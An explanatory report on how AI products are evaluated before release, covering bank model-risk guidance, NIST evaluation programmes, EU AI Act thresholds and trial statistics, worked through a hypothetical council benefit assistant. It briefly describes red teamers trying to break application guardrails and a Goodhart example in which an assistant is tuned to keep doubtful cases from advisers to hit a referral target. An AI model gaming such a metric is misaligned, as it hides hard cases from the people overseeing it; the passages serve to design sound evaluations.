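The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026 (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new guidance still covers validation, including the reasoning behind a model and the comparison of predictions with outcomes. But the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. The OCC had already begun to relax its approach in October 2025, when it told community banks that they did not have to validate their models every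 year (OCC, 2025). NIST's Playbook still cites the withdrawn 2011 guidance under Measure 1.3.

The April guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that can act on their own) because the agencies consider them novel and rapidly evolving. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objected that this left bankers to sort out many of the problems themselves. The agencies said they planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI.

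The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with its framework for bank examiners, which applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. The framework has sixteen components, including testing, performance monitoring, and internal audit and independent challenge. The OCC suggests that uses with more serious consequences may need more independent validation, however simple the technology. For example, a basic rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

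The OCC prepared this framework with the help of AI. A footnote states that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content, but it does not identify the tool, the reviewer or the passages that the AI drafted. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) names James M. Gallagher, the OCC's chief national bank examiner, as the official who signed the framework.

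The framework creates no new rules or expectations for banks. The OCC intends to update it regularly and does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Still, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that banks can learn from it what examiners may consider. For example, an examiner can ask who validated a bank's payment agent.

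Banks must still operate safely and obey the law, but a bank with a credit-scoring model in 2012 faced firmer expectations for independent validation than a bank with an AI agent faces today. *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* (Xiao, 2026) reports that some risk managers see supervision loosening too. They said US regulators were substituting banks' internal auditors for government supervisors, which could compromise independence. Bank validation methods are a good model for AI, but current US guidance does little to make banks apply them to generative systems.

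### Weekly updates and rented models

A sequence from design to operation suits a product that its developer finishes, tests and ships, but many AI products keep changing after release. Suppose the developer changes the benefit assistant every week. If two officers each spend three minutes marking each of the 500 answers, the marking takes 50 hours of staff time, and involving residents would add to that. Few councils would pay for that much staff time every week.

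The frameworks do not require an organisation to repeat every test after each update. NIST lets it repeat only the tasks that the update affects. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", a term that excludes changes the provider foresaw and planned for in the original assessment.

The developer can therefore agree with the council in advance which changes call for which tests. For a new greeting, a computer could rerun the 500 questions and flag any changed answers. For an amended benefit rule, the officers could mark the answers to the questions it affects. A new language model would need the full round, including the exercise with residents.

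Small changes can still add up. If each weekly update lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, the assistant would fall from 98.4% to about 93% in a year. The developer could not detect a single week's decline with the 500 questions, because it would amount to half a question. The developer should therefore compare each new version with both the previous week's version and the last one that went through the full round.

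Frequent updates make independent testing harder, since an outside tester cannot approve every version. Morrison Foerster reports that, under the OCC framework, a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks to how fast a system changes and how much it relies on another firm's models. This could justify either more or fewer independent checks on a fast-changing product. It would be better for independent testers to write the test questions, hide some of them from the engineers and decide which changes need a full round of testing. The developer could then run the routine tests itself.

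The objection is stronger for products built on another firm's model. The assistant's developer cannot check the assumptions or training data behind a model it rents, so it cannot carry out some of the design and development tasks. NIST acknowledges that outside technology may be opaque and that the supplier may tolerate more risk than its customer. Its main remedy, Manage 3.2, is to monitor such models as part of regular maintenance. The AI Act helps by requiring makers of general-purpose models to give documentation to firms that build on them, but a firm that has only the documentation still cannot check the training data directly.

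Banks faced this difficulty with models they bought from vendors. The 2011 guidance expected them to validate these models even if the vendor withheld the code. They could change the inputs to see how the outputs responded, and compare the results with those of other models. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists "streamlined expectations" for validating vendor models among the changes in the 2026 guidance. The assistant's developer could use the older methods too. It could change one fact about an imaginary household, such as its income, and check that the answer changed only when the benefit rules required it.

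The Center for Inclusive Change's *AI Actors Across the AI Lifecycle*, a comment on a draft of the AI RMF, proposed separate deployment stages for the developer and the buyer, and added a procurement stage. NIST kept a single deployment stage in its lifecycle diagram, although it describes procurement as a task elsewhere. Separate stages would have made it clearer that the council has to validate the assistant locally, whatever the developer has already tested.

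## Designing an evaluation for a particular product

A council that validates the benefit assistant itself needs an evaluation that fits its residents and rules. NIST has drafted a method for designing one, called the TEVV-Athlon framework, and has piloted a combination of tests on real products in a program called ARIA. It is also working on standard tests that can be used in the same form on many products.

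### The TEVV-Athlon framework

NIST published the framework as a draft, numbered AI 200-2, on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 6 October. It covers many kinds of AI, from statistical models to agents. The American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents it as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. An organisation that follows it builds its own assessment instead of working through a fixed list.

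The finished assessment is a TEVV-Athlon. It uses Events and Tools to produce data on Blocks, which UMBC's *NIST asks feedback on its TEVV-Athlon framework* describes as measurement domains. In the example below, a Block is something the council wants to know about, such as data protection. An Event is an occasion when someone tests the assistant, and a Tool is used to collect or score the data, such as an answer sheet or a computer script.

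The method has four stages. The risk consultant Marks (2026) explains in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* that the organisation settles its objectives before deciding what to measure, how to measure it and what the results mean.

In the "articulate and organize" stage, the council writes down that it must decide whether to put the assistant on its website, and what it would need to know to do so. Its main objective is for residents who rely on the assistant to claim what they are owed, on time. It also wants to keep their personal data safe and make sure hard cases reach an adviser.

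In the "define and construct" stage, the council turns these objectives into Blocks and chooses Events and Tools for each.

| Block | Event | Tool | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | A computer puts 300 invented households to the assistant | Script and marking rules | Share of answers that match the benefit rules |
| Residents' actions | 40 residents use the assistant and 40 use the council's existing web page to work out the same deadline | Answer sheet | Number in each group who write down a safe date |
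| Data protection | A security expert attacks the system for two days | Attack diary and server logs | Records exposed, and the effort it took |
| Referral to advisers | Advisers read 200 trial conversations | Form with reasons for referral | Hard cases that the assistant kept to itself |

The "apply and measure" stage consists of running the Events and collecting the data. Suppose 34 of the 40 residents who used the assistant wrote down a safe date, compared with 27 of the 40 who used the web page.

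In the "synthesize and interrogate" stage, the council works out what the results mean and looks for weaknesses in them. Eight people in each group used the council's second language. Four of the eight assistant users wrote down a safe date, compared with six of the eight web page users. The assistant did much better among everyone else, where 30 of 32 assistant users wrote down a safe date, compared with 21 of 32 web page users. Eight people per group are too few to show that the assistant is worse for residents who use the second language, but the council can't claim that it is better for them either. The council could run the Event again with more of these residents, or release the assistant in the main language only.

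Marks expects good evaluations to produce uncomfortable answers like this. Before relying on any result, he would want to know what the evaluators were trying to learn, why they chose their measurements, what assumptions or limits affected the results, and what they didn't test. A buyer who can't run any of the tests can still ask a vendor these questions about its evaluation report.

### Goodhart's law

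Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it can stop being a good measure. According to Marks, the TEVV-Athlon draft applies this to AI, warning that a developer who optimises a system for a particular benchmark may learn little about how it will perform in the real world. NIST proposes addressing this with several complementary kinds of evaluation, including tests in real conditions.

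The law applies to targets in contracts as well as to benchmarks. Suppose the assistant passes 15% of conversations to an adviser, and the council notices that better versions tend to pass on fewer. It offers the developer a bonus for getting below 10%. The developer could earn the bonus by improving the answers, but it would be faster to let the assistant answer doubtful cases itself. The rate then falls to 9% while wrong answers increase, so a low referral rate no longer indicates a good assistant. If the council also had advisers read a sample of the conversations, they would find cases that the assistant should have passed on.

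Using several measures makes this kind of distortion harder, though the developer could still optimise for all of them. Marks also warns that an organisation may start to treat completing the TEVV-Athlon as the goal and lose interest in its findings, because auditors want evidence and executives want simple results.

### The ARIA pilot

NIST's ARIA programme grew out of dissatisfaction with benchmarks. In *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) point out that a system's output is only the first step towards a harm. Someone has to see the output, interpret it and act on it, and the action has to have an effect. Benchmarks usually measure only the output. ARIA therefore has people use AI applications in controlled settings and records what happens.

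*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, ARIA 0.1. NIST built the pilot around three scenarios, each a harmless stand-in for a more serious risk.

| Scenario | What the application should do | What counts as a failure | The risk it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without giving away the plot | Revealing a twist, or withholding harmless information | Leaks of personal, proprietary or dangerous information |
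| Meal Planner | Suggest food that fits the user's diet and preferences | Including a forbidden ingredient, or withholding food advice | Harm from personalisation, such as bias |
| Pathfinder | Help plan a trip | Confidently stating false travel information | Confident falsehoods in general |

"Guardrail" is NIST's term for a rule about what the application may share and what it must withhold. An application violated a guardrail if it shared what it had to withhold or withheld what it was allowed to share, so one that refused to discuss any television series would also have failed. Counting both kinds of failure would suit the benefit assistant, which can harm residents by revealing someone's records or by refusing to explain a benefit.

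NIST tested the applications at three levels. In model testing, the applications answered a fixed script. The script for Meal Planner had eight prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, each adding a new condition, such as a nut allergy, a $50 budget or a guest with coeliac disease. In red teaming, people tried to break the guardrails, for example by getting Pathfinder to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. In field testing, people used the applications for their own purposes, such as planning a meal they might cook, until they felt they had the information they needed.

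The red teamers and field testers then filled in questionnaires. Field testers rated how helpful, accurate and complete the information was, and how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. Red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort the attacks took.

### Answers that the annotators could not give

Seven annotators read the 508 dialogues and made 1,582 annotations in five categories. The largest category was risk assessment, with 964 annotations by four people. The full pilot report (NIST, 2025) breaks down their answers on whether the application had violated a guardrail.

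| Answer | Number of annotations |
|---|---|
| Yes | 185 |
| No | 445 |
| Unable to determine | 111 |
| No answer, because of the reply to an earlier question | 223 |

The annotators reached the question 741 times and couldn't decide in 111 cases, or 15%. If none of the undecided cases were violations, the violation rate would be 25%. If all of them were, it would be 40%. Leaving them out gives 29%, but this assumes that the undecided cases resemble the decided ones. The true uncertainty is wider, because some of the 223 missing answers also followed an "unable to determine" on the earlier question. These percentages are shares of annotations, not dialogues, since many dialogues had more than one annotator.

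NIST also reports 267 "calibrated" answers, of which 49 were yes and 218 were no. That is a violation rate of only 18%, and nobody was undecided. Annotators usually calibrate by comparing their judgements and agreeing how to apply a question. This agreement may have removed false alarms, or the set may have contained easier dialogues.

Some guardrails were probably hard to judge from a transcript. A plot detail is a spoiler only for a person who has not reached that episode, so the annotator has to know what the tester had already watched. The council would face the same difficulty with the benefit assistant, because an officer can't mark "you can probably claim" right or wrong without knowing the household's income. The council can avoid much of this difficulty by giving testers invented households and showing the officers the details. It should still let officers answer "unable to determine"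 and report how often they did, because a forced yes or no would hide the cases they couldn't judge.

### How the CoRIx score combines the results

ARIA scores risk with the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), which arranges scores from 0 to 10 in a measurement tree. Higher scores mean more risk. The lowest branches hold scores for individual questions that annotators or testers answered. Each level above summarises the one below, first by who gave the answers, then by type of test, and finally in one score for the risk. The pilot's trees covered a single risk, poor validity and reliability.

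*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) sets out the mathematics. Whoever builds a tree chooses a summary function for each point where branches meet, and the choice affects the result. For example, a tree might have four data points in two pairs, (1, 3) and (2, 2). If the function is the mean, both pairs and the whole tree score 2. If it is the maximum, the pairs score 3 and 2, and the whole tree scores 3.

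NIST published full scores for three combinations of application and scenario. The last row of the table is calculated from the other rows for comparison.

| Score | Application A, Pathfinder | Application B, TV Spoilers | Application C, Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing (annotators only) | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming: annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Red teaming: testers | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
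| Red teaming: combined | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing: annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing: testers | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Field testing: combined | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
| Mean of the three types of test | 1.99 | 3.38 | 4.16 |

In all three trees, the overall score equals the highest score among the three types of test. That score came from red teaming for Application A, field testing for Application B and model testing for Application C. The method does not require using the maximum. One level down, NIST used the mean of the annotators' and testers' scores as the combined score for red teaming and for field testing.

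Taking the maximum is cautious, because good results elsewhere can't cancel out a bad one. But it also means one test can determine the overall score. Application C's 6.30 comes from its answers to the hamburger script, which keeps adding conditions. The people who planned their own meals with the application gave it 2.03. The application may have trouble with complicated requests, or the script may have been unrealistic, but a reader who saw only the overall score would not know to investigate. The maximum also tends to rise as evaluators add more tests, since each one is another chance for bad luck to produce a high score.

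Application B's score depends on a less visible choice, which is how to combine the field testers' five questionnaire scores. NIST's figures for the field testers match the median (the middle value) of those scores, although its figures for the annotators match means. Application B scored 5.00 for unhelpfulness, 1.67 for inaccuracy, 5.00 for incompleteness, 5.00 for dissatisfaction and 0 for revealing spoilers, which gives a median of 5.00 and a mean of 3.33. Using the mean would have lowered the combined field testing score to 3.46, below the red teaming score, and the overall score from 4.29 to 3.55.

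The "risk" in these five scores includes being unhelpful. The field testers' answers indicated no problem with spoilers, the danger the scenario was about, but raised the score because the testers found the application unhelpful and incomplete. That is a fault under NIST's two-sided guardrails, but a buyer who read 4.29 as a measure of the danger of a leak would misunderstand it.

NIST warns that comparisons between the three applications are not meaningful, because each one performed a different task. Application C scored 6.30 and Application A scored 2.88, but the difference could come from the applications, the scenarios or the scripts, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores. To compare two applications, NIST would have to give both the same scenario and score them the same way.

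Even then, one application might do better than another on some branches and worse on others. Greenberg and colleagues therefore define a strict ordering in which one tree ranks below another only if its score is no higher at any point. If a new version of the benefit assistant lowered the risk in field testing from 4 to 2 but raised it in red teaming from 2 to 3, neither version would rank below the other, and the council would have to decide which risk mattered more. They add that, until the trees can also show measurement uncertainty, they are better for describing a model than for comparing it with others. Greenberg and colleagues also suggest that visible branches could make scores harder to game, which seems plausible as long as buyers look at the branches and don't reward developers for the overall number.

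NIST plans to work on measuring uncertainty, weighting some indicators more than others, and writing future questionnaires and annotation questions together so that they match. In the pilot, staff linked the questions to the concept they wanted to measure only after testing.

### Draft practices for automated benchmarks

Two of ARIA's three types of test involved people, which makes those two slow and expensive to repeat. Automated benchmarks use software to administer the questions and score the answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft guidance on such tests, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. NIST accepts that benchmarks can't meet every objective, but considers them particularly useful to organisations that are short of time, expertise or money.

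In the draft, evaluators first define what they want to learn and select benchmarks, then run the evaluation, and then analyse and report the results. To choose between three language models, the assistant's developer would first define the ability it needed, such as applying benefit rules to a household. It would then choose questions that required this ability, run them on each model, check surprising failures for errors in the answer key, and publish results for individual questions as well as the average.

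The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten national and regional members, has built on the draft. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the group's first guidance, *Best Practice*, on 23 July. The guidance is for outside evaluators and explains a conflict between comparability and realism. Evaluators should score every model's answers by the same criteria, but they may need different prompts for different models, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look less capable than it is. A developer choosing a model for its product should keep its existing instructions the same for every model if it wants to know which works best with them. If it is willing to rewrite the instructions for the model it chooses, it should tune them for each model before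 comparing.

The network also warns that automation can lead evaluators to measure qualities that a computer can score easily instead of the ones they care about. For example, eleven residents misread the assistant's answer about the deadline, but a computer would have passed it because it was correct. The network advises evaluators to compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

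NIST had not published a final version of AI 800-2 by early December 2026. On 24 November, it published a draft on another kind of evaluation, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until 22 February. Uplift studies measure how much AI improves people's ability to do a task, compared with what they would otherwise use. The council's comparison between the assistant and its web page is a small example of one.

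### The Princeton comment on reliability

Researchers at Princeton University support AI 800-2 but think it focuses too much on accuracy. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Most of the runs involved agents that carry out tasks. The researchers divide reliability into four parts.

| Part | What evaluators check | Example for the benefit assistant |
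|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result | Ask the same question five times |
| Robustness | Whether small changes or technical faults cause failure | Reword the question, or disconnect the rules database |
| Predictability | Whether the system can recognise when it is likely to be wrong | Compare its stated confidence with its actual errors |
| Safety | How serious the failures are | Count wrong refusals separately from wrong opening hours |

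Suppose two versions of the assistant get the same score on a single run, each answering 98.4% of the 500 test questions correctly. One always fails the same eight questions, all about self-employed residents, so the council can send those residents straight to an adviser. The other has a 1.6% chance of failing each question on each run. Over five runs, it would answer only about 461 of the 500 questions correctly every time (0.984⁵ ≈ 0.92), and the council would have no particular group to redirect.

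The researchers ran each task five times and found that accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents often coped well with technical faults but failed when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Most agents also failed to predict which tasks they would get wrong, so a developer shouldn't assume that an assistant will call an adviser when it needs one.

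The researchers describe their findings as preliminary, and they used a limited set of benchmarks. More capable models have appeared since, so the size of the gap may have changed. Repeated runs would still be needed, because one run cannot measure consistency in any model. NIST's draft mentions the number of trials per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, while the researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement.

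They also found that errors in a benchmark can distort reliability scores more than accuracy scores. Some answer keys in τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, were wrong, so an agent that was rightly confident in a correct answer looked overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks they had checked, predictability scores improved for nearly all the agents. The council's officers should therefore check the marking rules before they conclude that the assistant is overconfident.

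### Testing on data that developers have not seen

NIST designed its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) to limit the contamination of training data with test questions. According to the programme's 24 July road map (NIST, 2026), outside organisations supply unpublished datasets, each with a task, and developers submit models. NIST runs the models on the data in a closed environment and publishes the scores, so developers can compare their models without seeing the questions.

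AITE started with three tests. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, each has between 641 and 10,000 trials, and the example is an open-source model from autumn 2025. In mid-August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed scores for that model only.

| Test | Task | Trials | Measure (lower is better) | Score, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | Classify images of tiny semiconductor devices | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
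| Human genome curation | Check whether software has correctly identified genetic variants | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
| Public safety | Say whether three video frames show an emergency | 3,000 | Detection cost, which weights false alarms and missed events | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

The example model's genome score is very poor. The measure gives equal weight to the rates of two kinds of error. If it is their average, as the name suggests, the model did worse than one that always answered "yes", which would score 0.5 by making all of one kind of error and none of the other. The three scores use different scales, so they don't show that the model is eight times better at spotting emergencies than at checking genomes.

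Only one model was listed, so the results didn't yet offer the comparison AITE exists to provide. The programme was in the first of four phases, in which NIST accepts very few new tests and models. NIST's *FAQs* also caution against expecting a model's results on these tasks to carry over to new data and tasks, although some generalisation may become possible as the number of tests grows.

A group of councils could in principle offer AITE a private set of benefit questions, since anyone who accepts its rules can participate. The councils would learn how well different models apply the benefit rules, but they would still have to test the assistant itself, because AITE tests only models.

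### Choosing between tailored and standard tests

A council should give most weight to tailored tests when it decides whether to release the assistant. The exercise with the 80 residents can show whether residents post their forms on time, which a standard test of legal reasoning can't. Standard tests are more useful earlier, when the developer needs to narrow a dozen possible models to three. These tests are inexpensive to run, and other people have already found some of their faults.

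The people who design a tailored test can make it easy, and outsiders would have no comparable score to check theirs against. Standard tests limit this freedom, but developers can train for a well-known benchmark and report only the benchmarks on which their model did well.

Councils can get some of the benefits of both by sharing part of the work. Ghosh (2026), in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, argues that open tasks and tools give evaluators a starting point, so they can spend their effort on expert knowledge and on checking the results. National benefit rules are the same everywhere, so 20 councils could write 400 questions on them together and each add 100 about local offices, languages and procedures. If a question takes an hour to write and check, the shared part would take 400 hours in total, compared with 8,000 if every council wrote its own.

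The councils could compare products on the 400 shared questions, provided they used the same marking rules and the same number of runs. They should keep these questions private and replace some each year, even though outsiders could check published questions more easily. They could publish the marking rules and a few sample questions instead. The local results would stay separate, because a council with four languages and a council with one would be setting different tests.

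Before seeing any results, each council should also decide how to combine the scores, just as the AI Act requires providers to fix their thresholds in advance. Application B's overall score in the ARIA pilot would have been 3.55 or 4.29 depending on whether NIST used a mean or a median for one set of answers.

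## From test results to a decision to release

Once the council has its test scores, somebody has to decide whether they are good enough to release the system. The frameworks describe how to make that decision but leave the organisation to set the pass mark. Showing that a system meets a strict pass mark takes far more testing than most people expect.

### The decision in the NIST framework

NIST spreads the decision over four subcategories. Under Map 1.5, the organisation determines and records its risk tolerance. Measure 2.6, the release test described earlier, compares the residual risk with that tolerance. Under Manage 1.1, the organisation decides whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or release should go ahead. Manage 1.4 calls for a record of the residual risk to buyers and end users.

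The council's limit under Measure 2.6 was one wrongly deterred household a quarter, and the first version of the benefit assistant exceeded it. The developer could have met the limit by making the assistant send every resident straight to the application form, but that version would have failed Manage 1.1 because a link to the form would do the same thing.

The developer decides whether to sell the assistant, and the council decides whether to put it on the website. Their risk tolerances may differ. Manage 1.4 should connect the two decisions, since the council cannot weigh a risk it doesn't know about. But it only calls for the developer to document the risks buyers face and does not mention sending them the document, so the council should ask for it.

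NIST defines residual risk in Manage 1.4 as the sum of all unmitigated risks, but that sum is hard to calculate when the harms differ in kind. The council can express a deterred household and a missed deadline in euros, but it has no obvious way to price a leak of information about residents' debts. It will probably have to set a separate limit for each harm and then consider them together.

### Who sets the threshold, and on what grounds

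Govern 2.3 makes an organisation's executives responsible for decisions about AI risk. At the council, this might be the head of the benefits service.

The residents who bear the harm have no guaranteed say. Measure 1.3 recommends consulting affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". This is close to circular, because an organisation with a high tolerance for risk can conclude that it need not consult the people who would suffer from it.

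Comparing the assistant with the existing service is one reasonable way to set a threshold, and Manage 2.1 already recommends considering non-AI alternatives. Suppose an audit finds that the council's telephone advisers wrongly deter one eligible household a quarter. The council could hold the assistant to the same number. But if the advisers speak to 500 eligible residents a quarter and the assistant to 3,000, the assistant would need one-sixth of the advisers' error rate. The council could instead require an equal rate and accept six deterred households a quarter, because the assistant advises 2,500 more people. Either choice is defensible, but the council should record its choice and the reason for it.

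The threshold should also depend on whether the council can undo the harm. A household that can later claim missed payments loses less than one that has already been evicted, so a council might accept more errors that delay payments than errors that lead to eviction.

The council must also decide whether its limit is an average or a maximum. If cases of wrongly deterred households occur at random and average one a quarter, about 26% of quarters will have two or more. To be 95% sure of having no more than one in a given quarter, the council would need an average of about 0.36 a quarter.

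### "Acceptable" risk in the EU AI Act

The AI Act has a different test, which the European Commission's *Article 9* page reproduces. The provider's safeguards must reduce the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, to a level that "is judged to be acceptable". The phrase does not specify who makes this judgment, but in practice it will usually be the provider, which runs the risk management process.

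Like NIST, the Act gives no figure, but it requires the provider to first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. The provider then adds controls for the risks it cannot eliminate and gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

Under the NIST framework, a developer can stop reducing a risk once it is within tolerance. On a literal reading of the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must still make any technically feasible design improvement. If the developer could prevent wrong refusals by redesigning the assistant, it could not just tell councils to have an adviser check each refusal. The phrase "technically feasible" does not mention cost, so it is unclear whether the developer would have to spend €2 million to prevent one wrong refusal a year.

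### How many clean trials a threshold takes

Zero failures in a small test is weak evidence that a system is reliable. A system that fails a quarter of the time would pass ten trials in a row about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). The organisation should therefore compare its threshold with an upper bound on the failure rate.

If a system's true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, its chance of completing *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* for which this chance is 5%. Any higher failure rate would have produced a clean run less than 5% of the time. For large *n*, the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so 300 clean cases were enough to support a failure rate below 1% in the earlier example.

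To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If any trial fails, the developer needs more trials to support the same claim. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses will still fail about 1,000 times in a million uses.

| Failures in the test | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Trials needed to support a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
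|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | About 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | About 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | About 10,500 |

The council can calculate the highest acceptable rate of wrong refusals from its limit of one deterred household per quarter, taken as an average. About 3,000 eligible residents ask the assistant about housing benefit each quarter, and one in four of those wrongly refused never apply. Four wrong refusals would therefore deter one household on average, so the assistant must wrongly refuse no more than 4 in 3,000 eligible residents, or 1 in 750. The redesigned assistant is never supposed to refuse anyone, but language models sometimes fail to follow their instructions. Showing that its rate stays below 1 in 750 takes about 2,250 trials with no wrong refusals.

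A safeguard reduces the amount of testing needed. If an adviser checks every discouraging answer and catches four out of five wrong ones, the council can accept an error rate of 1 in 150, which takes only 450 error-free trials to demonstrate. The council would also need evidence that the advisers catch that many.

Two officers who each spend three minutes per answer would need 225 hours in total to mark 2,250 answers. Testing against a threshold of 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean trials and 30,000 hours of marking. A computer could check for discouraging answers in less staff time, but it would miss some. If it missed one in five wrong refusals, 2,250 apparently clean trials would support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 600, rather than 1 in 750.

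A strict test will also reject some good systems. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would have about a 20% chance of failing at least once in 2,250 trials. The developer might then be tempted to change something minor and try again. But if it tested ten versions, each with a true failure rate of 1 in 750, at least one would have about a 40% chance of passing without a failure. The council should therefore ask how many versions the developer tested, and whether it used new questions each time.

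### When the trials are not representative

The 3/*n* rule works only if the trials resemble real use. Suppose 10% of eligible residents have complicated circumstances, such as self-employment or a lodger. The assistant wrongly refuses 1 in 50 of them and 1 in 10,000 of the other eligible residents. Its overall failure rate is about 1 in 480, which exceeds the council's limit of 1 in 750.

If 10% of the 2,250 test households had complicated circumstances, the assistant would have less than a 1% chance of a clean run. But if the developer wrote mostly simple cases and only 1% were complicated, the chance would be about 51%. A clean run would give the same upper bound in both cases, so the council couldn't tell from the score how many complicated households the test had included.

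Adding more simple cases would not solve this problem. The council should check the mix of test cases against its own records, including calls to the telephone line. It could also test complicated households separately. If these households made up a larger share of the test cases than of enquiries, the council would have to weight the results to estimate the overall rate.

The trials must also be independent. The developer might describe 225 households and word each description ten ways to get 2,250 trials. If the assistant's mistakes depend on the household's circumstances and not on the wording, the developer has tested only 225 cases. A run with no mistakes would then support an error rate below about 1 in 75, which is ten times the limit that 2,250 independent trials would support.

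### Accuracy on a benchmark and on similar questions

A related problem is that an accuracy score could measure two different things. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the particular questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all the questions that could have been in it.

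The assistant answered 492 of its 500 test questions correctly. If it always gives the same answers to those questions, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 98.4%. The confidence interval of about 97% to 99% given earlier applies to its generalized accuracy.

Evaluators often calculate the uncertainty by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, explains that this method is valid for generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy on the wider class of questions, but makes the confidence interval for benchmark accuracy too wide. One model may be significantly better than another on a benchmark without being significantly better on the wider class. The assistant's developer could truthfully report that a new model beat the old one on the 500 questions and still lack good evidence that it would do better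 on new questions.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond has difficult science questions, BIG-Bench Hard has reasoning tasks, and Global-MMLU Lite has questions in many languages. They compared the usual averages with a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a statistical method that other fields already use widely. In its simplest form, a GLMM estimates an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question:

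log-odds of a correct answer = ability − difficulty

The GLMM gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower confidence intervals. The narrower intervals depend on further assumptions, for example about how difficulty varies between questions, and could be misleading if those assumptions are wrong. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of the assumptions, and that doing so may reveal faults in the benchmark.

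The method also shows whether a mediocre score comes from inconsistent answers to the same question or from differences between questions. The models averaged about 83% on two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about simple tables and the other with logical arguments to judge as valid or invalid. When questions were repeated, the models answered more consistently on the table problems than on the logical arguments, but their results varied more from question to question. An evaluator who wanted a more precise score on the table problems would therefore gain more from adding new questions than from repeating old ones, while repeats would be more useful on the logical arguments.

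On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard each question was for the models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and models, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people. Either way, the council's officers should not assume they can identify the assistant's hardest cases by intuition.

A GLMM cannot make an unrepresentative benchmark representative, because generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark.

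### Assurance cases

Few organisations can run 300,000 trials, and a test of wrong refusals does not measure whether the rules file will be current next month. A decision to release therefore needs several kinds of evidence. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. When the argument is about safety, people usually call it a safety case. Nuclear and offshore oil operators in Britain have written safety cases for decades.

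An assurance case starts with a claim that could turn out to be false. Its author argues that the claim is true if a set of smaller claims are true, and supports each smaller claim with evidence. A rebuttal is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the connection between them. The author should answer each rebuttal or leave it visible in the case.

For the benefit assistant, the main claim might be that it wrongly deters at most one eligible household a quarter on average. The argument is the calculation above, which multiplies the number of eligible residents who ask by the rate of wrong refusals and by the share of wrongly refused residents who give up.

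| Smaller claim | Evidence | Rebuttal | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant wrongly refuses fewer than 1 in 750 eligible residents | 2,250 clean trials | The test households may be simpler than real ones | Officers matched the mix to website and telephone records |
| No more than a quarter of wrongly refused residents give up | 15 of 60 residents in a trial said they would not apply | People who are behind on their rent may give up more easily | None yet |
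| About 3,000 eligible residents ask each quarter | Website records | Enquiries may rise after a rent increase | Staff recalculate the risk each month |
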